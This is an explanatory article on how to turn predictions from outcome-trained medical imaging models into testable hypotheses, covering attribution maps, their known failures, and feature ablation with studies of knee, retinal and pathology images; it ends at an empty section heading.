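# Turning signals found by outcome-trained models into hypotheses experts can test

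## What an outcome-trained model is and why its signal needs translating

An outcome-trained model is a machine-learning model that learns from what later happened to patients, or from something measured on them, rather than from experts' readings of their images. Researchers give it an X-ray, a photograph of the retina, a tissue slide or an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), along with a record of an event such as death or relapse, or of a value such as a blood count. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its output tracks that record. Some of these models predict better than the signs specialists look for, and some predict things nobody knew could be predicted from the image. But the output is only a number, and turning it into a sign that a person can see, measure and check in new patients takes separate research, with its own methods and sources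 of error.

### What each kind of label lets a model learn

A label is the answer that comes with each training image. In many medical datasets, the label is an expert's opinion, such as a radiologist's grade for an X-ray or a cardiologist's diagnosis for an ECG. Nightingale Open Science, a platform that hosts medical images for research, instead links each image to "what happened to the patient, not a doctor's interpretation of the image".

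*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) sets out what the best possible model returns for a given training objective. If training penalises squared error, that model returns the average label among all cases with the same input. A model trained on radiologists' grades $L$ of images $X$ therefore approaches $E[L \mid X]$, the average grade for a given image, while a model trained on patients' outcomes $Y$ approaches $E[Y \mid X]$, the average outcome for that image.

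Suppose radiologists grade a knee by the width of the joint space and by bony spurs, and ignore the texture of the bone. Two X-rays that differ only in texture get the same average grade, so a model that predicts the average grade perfectly gives them the same score, even if patients with coarse bone have twice as much pain. Such a model can still beat a single radiologist, because it averages out individual slips, but it cannot learn a sign that none of the radiologists uses. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point, that training on clinicians' assessments turns clinicians' performance into a ceiling. The model also learns the errors that radiologists share, as *Artificial intelligence tools trained on human-labeled data reflect human biases* (Lenskjold, Brejnebøl and colleagues) argues from a cohort of 8,273 knee patients.

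Outcome labels have problems of their own. Many American health systems record a death only if it happens in the hospital, and only about a third of the country's deaths happen there. The labels also depend on who got treatment and who came back for a second visit. A model that can use anything in the image that correlates with the outcome can also use irrelevant features.

### A model that predicted knee pain

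Osteoarthritis, the gradual breakdown of a joint, shows what outcome labels can add. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, and most of the gap remains when researchers compare knees that radiologists have graded as equally damaged. Either the extra pain comes from outside the knee, from stress for example, or the grading misses something inside it. The second explanation is plausible because the standard 0-to-4 scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, was developed decades ago in white British populations.

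In 2021 Pierson and colleagues published a test of the two explanations. They trained a neural network to predict, from a knee X-ray alone, the pain score the patient reported for that knee. The data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, one for each knee at each visit. All the results come from 1,295 of these patients, whom the team had set aside. In that group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale than other patients' scores.

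To see how much of the gap a measure of damage accounts for, the team fitted a regression of pain on two things, racial group and that measure. The coefficient on group is the gap that remains between patients with equally damaged knees. With the radiologists' grade as the measure, 9.7 points remained. With the network's prediction, 6.1 remained. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the model for 43%. (Balagopalan and colleagues write that the model "eliminated" the disparities, which is too strong, since more than half of the gap was still there.)

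The network did more than reweight the known features, meaning the signs and measurements that experts already use for the same prediction. Nineteen such readings, including the grade, together explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, but the regression coefficient relating prediction to pain was 0.94 before the team controlled for them and 0.95 after. Controlling for race, income and education lowered the coefficient only to 0.83, so the network was not simply recognising a patient's group and guessing pain from that. Networks trained at four of the five recruitment sites and tested at the fifth explained on average 13% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. These shares are large enough for studying a gap between groups but too small to be of much use for predicting one person's pain.

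The team could not identify which property of the knee carried the extra signal. They covered one patch of the X-ray at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the example they show, the patches that mattered were in and around the joint space, where a radiologist would already look. A surgeon who reads the study learns that something in the X-ray is associated with pain, but cannot look for it in the next patient without running the network.

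People can't read the answer off the network's parameters either. Most parts of a neural network don't stand for anything specific, unlike the coefficients in a hand-built statistical model, each of which stands for something, such as the strength of one relation. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a single unit in an image network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees.

For some purposes, the number a model outputs is enough on its own. Ziad Obermeyer led a study that predicted sudden cardiac death from ECGs. In Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, he says a doctor can use the model to decide who gets further tests without believing it at all. But unless someone names the signal, a pathologist doesn't know what to look for under the microscope, and a sceptic has no definite claim to refute.

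### The numbers that describe a signal

A risk score is a number a model gives each case, and a higher score means the model rates the outcome as more likely. A patient who scores 0.8 ranks above one who scores 0.2, but these scores can be read as chances of 80% and 20% only if they have been checked against actual outcomes. For example, about 80 of every 100 patients who score 0.8 should go on to have the outcome.

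The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores rank people. It is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients who died had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who lived had scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who died with each who lived gives six pairs. The patient who died has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) tried to explain only models that reached an AUC of roughly 0.8, because a model that ranks patients poorly may have learned nothing worth explaining.

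When the timing of the outcome matters, studies usually report a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which an event occurs in two groups among people who have not yet had it. If 20 of 1,000 patients with some feature die in a month, and 10 of 1,000 without it, the hazard ratio for that month is 2. Over a longer period, the ratio of total deaths can be lower than the hazard ratio. If the hazard ratio stays at 2 for ten years and half of the patients without the feature survive that long, then 0.5², or a quarter, of those with it survive. By then, 75% of patients with the feature have died, compared with 50% of those without it, so the proportion who have died is 1.5 times as high.

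All these figures make a hypothesis look stronger than it is if researchers compute them on the cases that suggested it. Held-back data are cases that researchers set aside before any exploration and use only to test the finished hypothesis. If a team tries 100 candidate features, none of which is connected to the outcome, and keeps those that pass a 5% significance test, about five will pass by luck. Each of those five has only a 5% chance of passing again on held-back data, so most likely none will. This protection works only once, because a team that looks at the held-back cases, revises its feature and tests again on the same cases has turned them into exploration data.

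### Where, what and why

An explanation of a model's prediction may identify where in the image the evidence lies, what about that place matters, or why it is associated with the outcome. Many published explanations identify only where the evidence lies.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show that knowing which part of an input influenced a model's prediction is far from knowing what in that part mattered. In their example, a network identifies a photograph as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. An attribution map, which is a picture that marks how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction according to some formula, highlights the bird's head, above all the black eye and a red stripe. The map doesn't show whether the colour or the shape mattered, or how much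 the head mattered compared with the feathers. When the researchers split the map by the network's internal channels, the largest single contribution came from a dotted texture, which they located on the bird's body, and not from the red stripe that someone looking only at the map would probably have named.

The knee study has the same ambiguity. A bright patch over the joint space could reflect the width of the gap, the density of the bone beside it, the roughness of an edge, or several of these together.

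Explaining why a visible feature helps a model's prediction takes knowledge from outside the image. Lang and colleagues generated altered versions of medical images to show what a model responds to, then asked a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists why each change might help the prediction. In photographs of the outer eye, eye makeup was one of the visible changes associated with a prediction of low haemoglobin (the oxygen carrier in blood). In chest X-rays, underexposure of the film was associated with a prediction of abnormality. Both features were easy to identify, but neither was a sign of disease.

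Makeup does not lower haemoglobin, so the likely reason for the association is a confounder, a factor linked to both the feature and the outcome that can make them occur together even if neither causes the other. Sex is a natural candidate. In an invented group of 100 women, 50 wear makeup, and ten of the wearers and ten of the non-wearers have low haemoglobin. In a group of 100 men, none wear makeup and five have low haemoglobin. Across all 200 people, low haemoglobin affects 10 of 50 makeup wearers (20%) and 15 of 150 others (10%), so makeup seems to double the risk. Among the women alone, the rate is 20% with or without makeup. This pattern is common, and a model trained on the pooled data can use makeup to improve its predictions.

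### Claims about the model, about patients and about the body

Once a team has a candidate feature, call it F, it can assert three quite different things:

- About the model: the model uses F.
- About patients: F predicts the outcome.
- About the body: F reflects a process that leads to the outcome.

Freiesleben and colleagues warn against conflating the first of these with the other two. They argue that auditing a model and learning about the world from it are separate goals, and that much work on explanation does not make clear which one it serves. They add that analyzing a predictive model yields only associations unless researchers bring in further assumptions, so the model alone cannot support a claim about the body.

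An invented example shows how a claim about the model can be true while the related claims about patients and the body are false. Suppose feature F is a thin pale line below the kneecap, and a model trained on 1,000 X-rays from one hospital gives higher scores to knees with the line. The score falls when researchers paint the line out and rises when they paint it in, so the claim that the model responds to F is true. At this hospital, 200 of the X-rays have the line, and 120 of those patients (60%) report severe pain, compared with 240 of the other 800 (30%). But the line is a fault of an ageing X-ray machine used in the pain clinic. At a second hospital, the same type of machine is used for all patients, and 30% report severe pain with or without the line. The claim that F predicts pain in patients generally is therefore false. The claim about the body is also false, because nothing in the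 knee produces the line.

If instead every hospital kept its oldest machine in the pain clinic, the line would predict pain in held-back data and in other cities. The claim about patients would then be true, although the claim about the body would still be false. Comparing patients within the same clinic would expose the mistake, but replicating the result at another hospital would not.

A hypothesis can also be true of patients without explaining what the model detected. A radiologist might study a map that highlights the area below the kneecap, notice swelling in the fat there, and show that the swelling predicts pain. That could be a real discovery even if the model responded only to the line.

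Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the next, so each needs its own test. The claim about the model needs an intervention on the image, the claim about patients needs fresh cases, and the claim about the body needs biological evidence. The knee study offers good evidence that something in the X-ray predicts pain beyond the known features, but it doesn't identify a feature F that any of the three claims could be about. In Obermeyer's ECG study, the team named a feature, and Scientific American reports that heart scans of some high-risk patients showed scarring consistent with it. That link is a claim about the body, and biopsies have yet to confirm it.

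### The order of the work

Getting from a risk score to a testable feature takes five steps. Researchers first locate the evidence behind the score, usually with attribution maps. They then mask or delete that part of the input and measure how the prediction or its accuracy changes, which is called feature ablation. If the prediction does depend on that part, they alter it. Counterfactual images, which are synthetic versions of real images changed so that the model's prediction changes, can show whether width, colour or texture makes the difference. People then name what they see in the altered images, in words exact enough for someone else to score the feature without the model. Finally, they test the named feature on data not used in the earlier steps.

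The same order can be followed outside medicine. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) describes how Ludwig and Mullainathan used defendants' mug shots to predict whether judges would detain them before trial. Their procedure put two facial features into words, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", and both held up on data that had been set aside for testing.

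## Finding where the evidence lies with attribution maps

An attribution map, also known as a saliency map or heat map, assigns a number to each part of an image and highlights the parts with high values. Several formulas can produce these numbers, and they measure different things, so two maps of the same prediction can differ without either containing an error.

### How the main maps are made

The simplest map uses the gradient. Write $S(x)$ for the risk score of image $x$, and $x_i$ for the brightness of pixel $i$. The value at that pixel is

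$$G_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the score changes when pixel $i$ becomes slightly brighter and every other pixel stays as it is.

Because the gradient covers only tiny changes, it fails where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as a single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, even though that input accounts for the whole score. Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline $x'$, usually an all-black image. It fades the image in from the baseline, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies by the total change in the pixel:

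$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The values for all the pixels add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness. If the image scores 0.8 and the black image scores 0, these values add up to 0.8.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with brightness 1 and 3, and the baseline is black. If the model is $S = 2x_1 + x_2$, the score is 5. The gradients are 2 and 1, and the integrated gradients are 1 × 2 = 2 and 3 × 1 = 3, which add up to the score. The gradient map highlights the first pixel and the integrated gradients map highlights the second. Both are right, because a little extra brightness matters more at the first pixel but the second contributes more of the score.

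Now suppose the model is $S = \min(x_1, x_2)$, an example Sundararajan and colleagues also use. The score is 1. As the image fades in, the two pixels have brightness $\alpha$ and $3\alpha$, so the first is always the smaller and only its brightness affects the score. The integrated gradients are therefore 1 and 0. But the 0 doesn't mean that the second pixel has no effect, because blackening either pixel takes the score from 1 to 0. The Shapley value, a rival formula, switches the pixels on one at a time and averages over the possible orders. Whichever pixel comes second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

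Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on a coarser grid. A convolutional network, long the usual kind for images, passes the image through layers of filters. In the last of these layers, each filter $k$ produces a small grid $A^k$ that records how strongly it responded at each place. Grad-CAM first gives each filter a weight, the average gradient of the score over the grid's $Z$ cells, and then adds up the weighted grids:

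$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Suppose one filter has a weight of 0.5 and responds with 4 in the left cell and 0 in the right, while another has a weight of −1 and responds with 1 and 3. The left cell gets 2 − 1 = 1. The right cell gets 0 − 3 = −3, which ReLU changes to 0, so the cell is blank on the map even though it holds strong evidence for a lower score. A Grad-CAM map of a risk score can therefore miss signs of low risk unless the researcher also maps the score with its sign reversed.

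The grid was 14 × 14 in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. On an image 224 pixels wide, each grid cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and software smooths the edges between blocks. The map may not distinguish fine structures, such as small blood vessels, from whatever else is in the same grid cell.

Pathologists' slides need another approach, because a scanned slide is too large for most networks to process whole. Software cuts it into hundreds or tens of thousands of patches, and an encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers $h_i$. The model gives each patch a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

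$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad h_{\text{slide}} = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

Three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts from the weighted average $h_{\text{slide}}$, and researchers colour the slide by the weights. A weight measures how much a patch contributes to the average, but not whether the patch raises or lowers the predicted risk.

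### The retinal study that made the approach known

Attribution maps became widely known in medicine through a study of fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017; journal version 2018) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 patients from an American eye-screening service. Eye doctors did not think they could read some of the prediction targets, such as the patient's sex, from a photograph.

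To find out what the networks were using, the team had three ophthalmologists review 100 maps for each target. They saw the maps in shuffled order, without knowing the target, and ticked the features each map highlighted. The last three columns below give the share of maps in which they agreed on a feature.

| Target | Accuracy (error from always guessing the average) | Vessels | Optic disc | Nonspecific |
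|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | off by 3.26 years (7.06) | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Current smoking | AUC 0.71 | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| Systolic blood pressure | off by 11.35 mmHg (14.57) | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | off by 1.39 points (1.67) | 78% | 32% | 46% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | off by 6.42 mmHg (7.83) | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| Body mass index | off by 3.29 (3.62) | 1% | 6% | 99% |

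The HbA1c figures come from the American patients, most of whom had diabetes, and the other accuracy figures come from UK Biobank. A network that predicted heart attacks and similar events within five years reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a European risk calculator. Combining the two also gave 0.72, so adding the photograph did not measurably improve the calculator's predictions, although the comparison included only 105 events.

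The maps were a reasonable first step, but they are weaker evidence than the table suggests. They came from separate, smaller networks with built-in attention, which were less accurate than the networks that produced the reported results. So nobody knows whether the network with an AUC of 0.97 for sex also relied on the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye). The maps for age, smoking and systolic pressure all highlighted the vessels, so they can't explain how the networks told the three apart. Poplin and colleagues say the width, branching and twisting of vessels may reflect the health of the circulation, but the maps don't distinguish between these features. For body mass index, the team suggests that the signal is spread across the whole image, but a small network that had learned very little might produce the same diffuse map.

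Other groups soon built on the predictions. *Integrating electrocardiogram and fundus images for early detection of cardiovascular diseases* (2025) lists successors including RetiAGE, which estimates biological age from the retina, and RETI-CVD, which predicts cardiovascular disease. One group tested the location that the maps highlighted by extracting the vessels from each photograph and giving a network only those. The network predicted high blood pressure with an AUC of 0.65, according to *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024), which is direct evidence that the vessels carry some of the signal, though not much of it. Other groups looked for measurable features behind the prediction of sex.

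### Checking that a map depends on the model

An attribution map can look convincing yet have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map after each step. A map that reflects what the network learned should change. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

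The checks covered a network that recognises objects in photographs and small networks that classify handwritten digits or clothes. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every layer was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers quickly scrambled the signs of the values, but a person could still make out the bird from the test photograph in the map after several more layers had been randomised.

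The bird shows through whatever the gradients are, because integrated gradients multiply them by $x_i - x'_i$, which is the image itself when the baseline is black. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. Edges in a medical image are often anatomy, such as the wall of a vessel or the margin of a joint, so an expert could easily find a map of edges plausible.

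*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of a sanity check depends on the images used. It tests the methods on images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object and passed. Researchers still use the original check on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). However, passing doesn't prove that a map is faithful, because a map can depend on the network's parameters and still misrepresent what the network uses.

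### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Another test is whether a map finds disease that experts have already marked. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied eight kinds of map to networks that detect a collapsed lung or pneumonia on chest X-rays. They scored each map by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel inside the marked region has a higher value than every pixel outside it. For comparison, they averaged all the marked regions from the training and validation images into one mask and used it for every test patient. They also trained networks directly on the marked regions.

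| Score for locating disease | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the eight maps | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best of the eight maps | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds regions from integrated gradients, beat the fixed mask on both diseases, but it failed the randomisation check on both. Guided backpropagation passed that check here after failing it in the earlier study, which suggests that the check's result depends on the data and on where researchers set the threshold.

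Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice from different random starting points and compared the maps on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. For collapsed lungs, the average similarity ranged from 0.176 to 0.643 depending on the mapping method, while two networks trained to outline the disease scored 0.976. Two equally accurate networks may use different evidence, so low similarity does not prove that either map is wrong. But a team that maps only one network may study a location that a second training run would not have highlighted.

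A later study by Saporta, Gui and colleagues, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), tested seven methods on ten common findings, and all seven consistently did worse than radiologists, Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. According to the study's abstract, the gap between Grad-CAM and the human benchmark was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the model was more confident. A new sign that experts have overlooked may well be small or faint, and Grad-CAM is poorly suited to locating such signs.

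An accurate map can still score low in these benchmarks. For example, the chest tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung lies largely outside the marked region, but if a network relies on the tube, its map should highlight it. Sundararajan and colleagues had pointed out in 2017 that a location score cannot distinguish a bad map from an accurate map of a flawed model. The benchmarks also measure only how well maps locate known disease, because experts cannot outline a sign they don't know about. The results may therefore not apply to unknown signals found by outcome-trained models.

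### Attention weights on pathology slides

Models use attention weights to compute their predictions, but the patches with the highest weights are not necessarily the evidence for those predictions. *GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) tested this on nine datasets and nine model designs, using Macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that counts each diagnosis equally. The top-weighted patches were not enough to preserve the models' performance, as Macro-F1 fell by 0.078 on average when the models received only those patches. The models could mostly do without them, since Macro-F1 changed by only 0.033 when those patches were removed.

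Redundancy explains part of this. On one dataset, Li and Su searched each slide for small sets of patches that, used alone, kept the predicted class the same and lowered its probability by at most 0.05. In about 73% of the slides, they found at least two such sets, each of eight patches, with no patch in common. A pathologist who studies only the brightest patches may therefore see one source of evidence and miss another that would have supported the prediction just as well. Li and Su were promoting their own patch-selection method, so they had a reason to look for faults in attention, but the test is simple enough for any team to repeat.

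Some researchers already claim less for these maps. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) presents its heat maps as "qualitative, pathology-reviewed evidence rather than pixel-level validation", after pathologists confirmed that the bright areas were consistent with tumour. It also rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 within each slide, which is convenient for display but gives every slide a patch at full brightness, even when no patch stands out much.

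### Proofs that some maps can be uninformative

Better engineering might fix some of these failures, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that part of the problem lies in the formulas. The theorem covers methods that are both complete, in the sense above, and linear. For a linear method, if a score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, the value the method assigns to each pixel depends only on that pixel's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

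Suppose a model's input is a single pixel, and its score is 0.2 when the pixel is black and 0.7 at the pixel's actual brightness. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, however the score changes in between. In one such model, the score rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.7. In another, it rises to 0.9 halfway and is falling when it reaches 0.7. Brightening the pixel slightly would raise the first model's score and lower the second's, but the attribution is 0.5 in both. It would also be 0.5 in a third model whose score is flat around the actual brightness.

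The theorem extends this to images with many pixels. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as a score that rises with a feature and one that falls. Sensitivity is the share of cases of one kind that the person identifies correctly, and specificity is the share for the other. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, in the worst case over all the models a moderately flexible network can represent,

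$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than tossing a coin. This is a statement about guarantees. It does not imply that every map of every trained network is useless.

To test this in practice, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the attributions with how the scores changed when they altered the inputs. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and two related methods sometimes did much better on tables of measurements, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, while clinical signs span many pixels, so the results may be too pessimistic about attribution to regions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers some support for using regions. It proves that attribution to individual features fails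 even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, but gives a positive result for attribution to groups of features.

Choosing a method because it satisfies sensible axioms does not avoid the theorem either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that for each of several sets of axioms, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies the whole set. One of those sets includes linearity and completeness, the two properties the theorem needs.

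Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to learn about the model, then running it many times on altered inputs. They calculate how many runs this takes for a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray. If the model's score cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in those pixels moves the score by more than 1%. The test detects such an effect more than 90% of the time and gives no false alarms.

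### What a map can support

Defenders of attribution maps reply that a map doesn't need to be exact to expose a gross error. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM helped them identify bias in a dataset, and that it helped untrained users pick the stronger of two networks even when both made the same predictions. If a map of a pneumonia model highlights a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, a researcher has good reason to cover the label and run the model again. But a map that doesn't highlight the label doesn't rule out that the model relies on it, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an attribution of zero guarantees nothing for this kind of feature.

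A map can justify at most a hypothesis about location, which masking can test. From the retinal maps, for example, a team could propose that covering the optic disc lowers a network's AUC for sex more than covering an equally large patch elsewhere. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) define such claims strictly in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. They call a set of pixels sufficient if the classification stays the same when everything else is masked, and necessary if masking the set changes it.

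An attribution map can identify a region, such as the joint space in the knee study, but it does not show which property of that region matters, even if the region passes both tests. Kelly and colleagues distinguish between asking which features support a prediction and asking what would have to change for the prediction to change, and attribution addresses only the first question.

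## Removing features to see what the prediction depends on

An attribution map suggests where the evidence for a prediction lies, and feature ablation tests the suggestion by removing that part. For a single case, the effect of removing part $R$ from image $x$ is

$$\Delta_R(x) = S(x) - S(x_{-R}),$$

where $x_{-R}$ is the image without that part. If a knee X-ray scores 0.8, and covering the joint space brings the score down to 0.5, the effect is 0.3. For a whole group of patients, studies usually report the fall in AUC instead. The two measures can disagree. A mask that lowers every patient's score by 0.3 leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUC stays the same.

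Researchers can also remove everything except $R$ to test whether $R$ alone is enough for the prediction. For example, giving a heart model one ECG lead instead of the usual twelve shows how well it can predict from that lead alone.

### Ways to remove a feature

The simplest way to remove part of an image is to cover it with a uniform colour, but any colour can itself affect the prediction. Air looks black on a chest X-ray, so a black square over the heart resembles a pocket of air. Kelly and colleagues use masking to define necessary and sufficient pixels, and they fill the masked pixels with a preset value, typically 0. A region that passes their tests with a black fill could fail with a grey one.

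Filtering removes detail of a certain size from the whole image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine. A low-pass filter keeps the broad patterns, which blurs the image. A high-pass filter keeps the fine ones, which leaves edges and texture without the overall shading. Researchers can use filtering to test what size of detail a prediction depends on, and masking to test which parts of the image it depends on.

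On pathology slides, researchers can delete patches of tissue or insert patches from another slide. Whichever method they use, they must also decide whether to run the original model on the altered images or train a new one on them.

### Anaemia in photographs of the retina

In *Detecting Anemia from Retinal Fundus Images*, Mitani, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin, using blood tests as labels. They used data from 57,163 people in UK Biobank and set aside 11,388 of them for validation. Retinal photographs alone gave an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.73 for age, sex, blood pressure and similar information.

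To find the source of the signal, the team covered parts of the photographs. For each mask, they trained and tested three new networks on masked photographs.

| Part covered | Approximate share of the image covered when the AUC began to fall |
|---|---|
| Top and bottom | 80% |
| Outer rim | 40% |
| Central circle | 40% |
| Horizontal stripe through the middle | 20% |

(The paper also reports an AUC drop of about 3% for a stripe covering only 10% of the image, the largest drop for any mask of that size.)

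The stripe covers both the macula, the area of sharpest vision, and the optic disc. The central circle covers the macula but not the disc, and it hurt the predictions less. From this difference, Mitani and colleagues concluded that fine features around the disc are crucial. That is a reasonable guess, but none of their masks covered the disc alone, and the stripe also hides parts of the large vessels that run out from it.

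The team tested whether the networks simply detected a pale retina by blurring the photographs, which should hardly affect that cue. A blur strong enough to smear out small vessels lowered the AUC for moderate anaemia from 0.92 to 0.83, so fine detail matters. Paleness may still contribute, since 0.83 is far better than guessing. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Parameters and Diseases From Ophthalmic Imaging*, the networks also beat chance on photographs whose pixels the team had randomly scrambled, which leaves only the mix of colours. The experiments may understate the role of paleness, because the training software randomly varied the brightness and colour saturation of each photograph. This made overall paleness a less reliable cue for the networks than it would be for a doctor.

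In *Foundation model-based haemoglobin concentration estimation and anaemia risk assessment*, Kwak, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered a feature instead of hiding it. They trained models on photographs from Korean adults, then used software to outline the arteries and changed only the pixels inside the outlines. Making the arteries 10% darker lowered the predicted haemoglobin by 0.91 g/dL, and making them 10% brighter raised it by 0.43 g/dL. Changing their colour saturation by 10% in either direction moved the prediction by about 0.9 g/dL. These are large effects for a model whose average error is 0.70 g/dL. The same changes to the whole photograph had little effect.

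This suggests that the model responds to the colour of the arteries relative to their surroundings, which is a more specific hypothesis than any suggested by the masks. But Kwak and colleagues also trained the model on randomly altered images, and such alterations usually include changes to brightness and colour. That training could explain why changes to the whole photograph made so little difference. The model had also never been trained on photographs in which only the arteries had a different colour.

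### Altered images are unlike the training images

A network can lose much of its accuracy just because the altered images are unlike those it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The lost pixels therefore account for about 13 points of the 76-point fall, and the mismatch between training and test images accounts for the other 63.

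Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), is to make the same change to the training and test images and train a new model from scratch. They checked it on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. When they removed the other 12 first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, although no information had been lost. When they retrained, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

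Hooker and colleagues then used ROAR to judge attribution maps by removing the pixels each map ranked highest. The basic methods they tested, including the plain gradient and integrated gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues needed 540 altered datasets, with five training runs on each. They also acknowledge that the retrained model is a different model, so its performance may not show what the original relied on. *GANMEX*, a 2020 paper on attribution, describes ROAR as more an indicator of the key features in the dataset, whereas a test without retraining measures the particular model. Suppose a model relies on the optic disc, and the vessels elsewhere carry the same information. A new model trained without the disc will learn to use the vessels and do just as well, so the test will miss the original model's dependence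 on the disc.

| | AUC falls | AUC holds |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, altered images | The model relies on the part, or the alteration itself disrupts the prediction | The model can manage without the part as long as the rest is there |
| New model, trained on altered images | The part holds information that the rest lacks | The rest holds enough information, whatever the original model used |

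Researchers should run both tests when they can. If the AUC falls sharply for the original model but not for the new one, the original model may have relied on the masked part, or the mask itself may have disrupted the model. Researchers need a control mask to distinguish between these explanations.

The control has to match the mask in shape as well as size. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, randomly removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained the model. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. When scattered pixels are removed, the neighbouring pixels that remain hold almost the same information, whereas a rectangle can remove a bird's whole head. They also found that smoothing an attribution map improved its ROAR score in at least 74 of 81 comparisons, although smoothing cannot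 add information about the model.

### Deleting and inserting tissue

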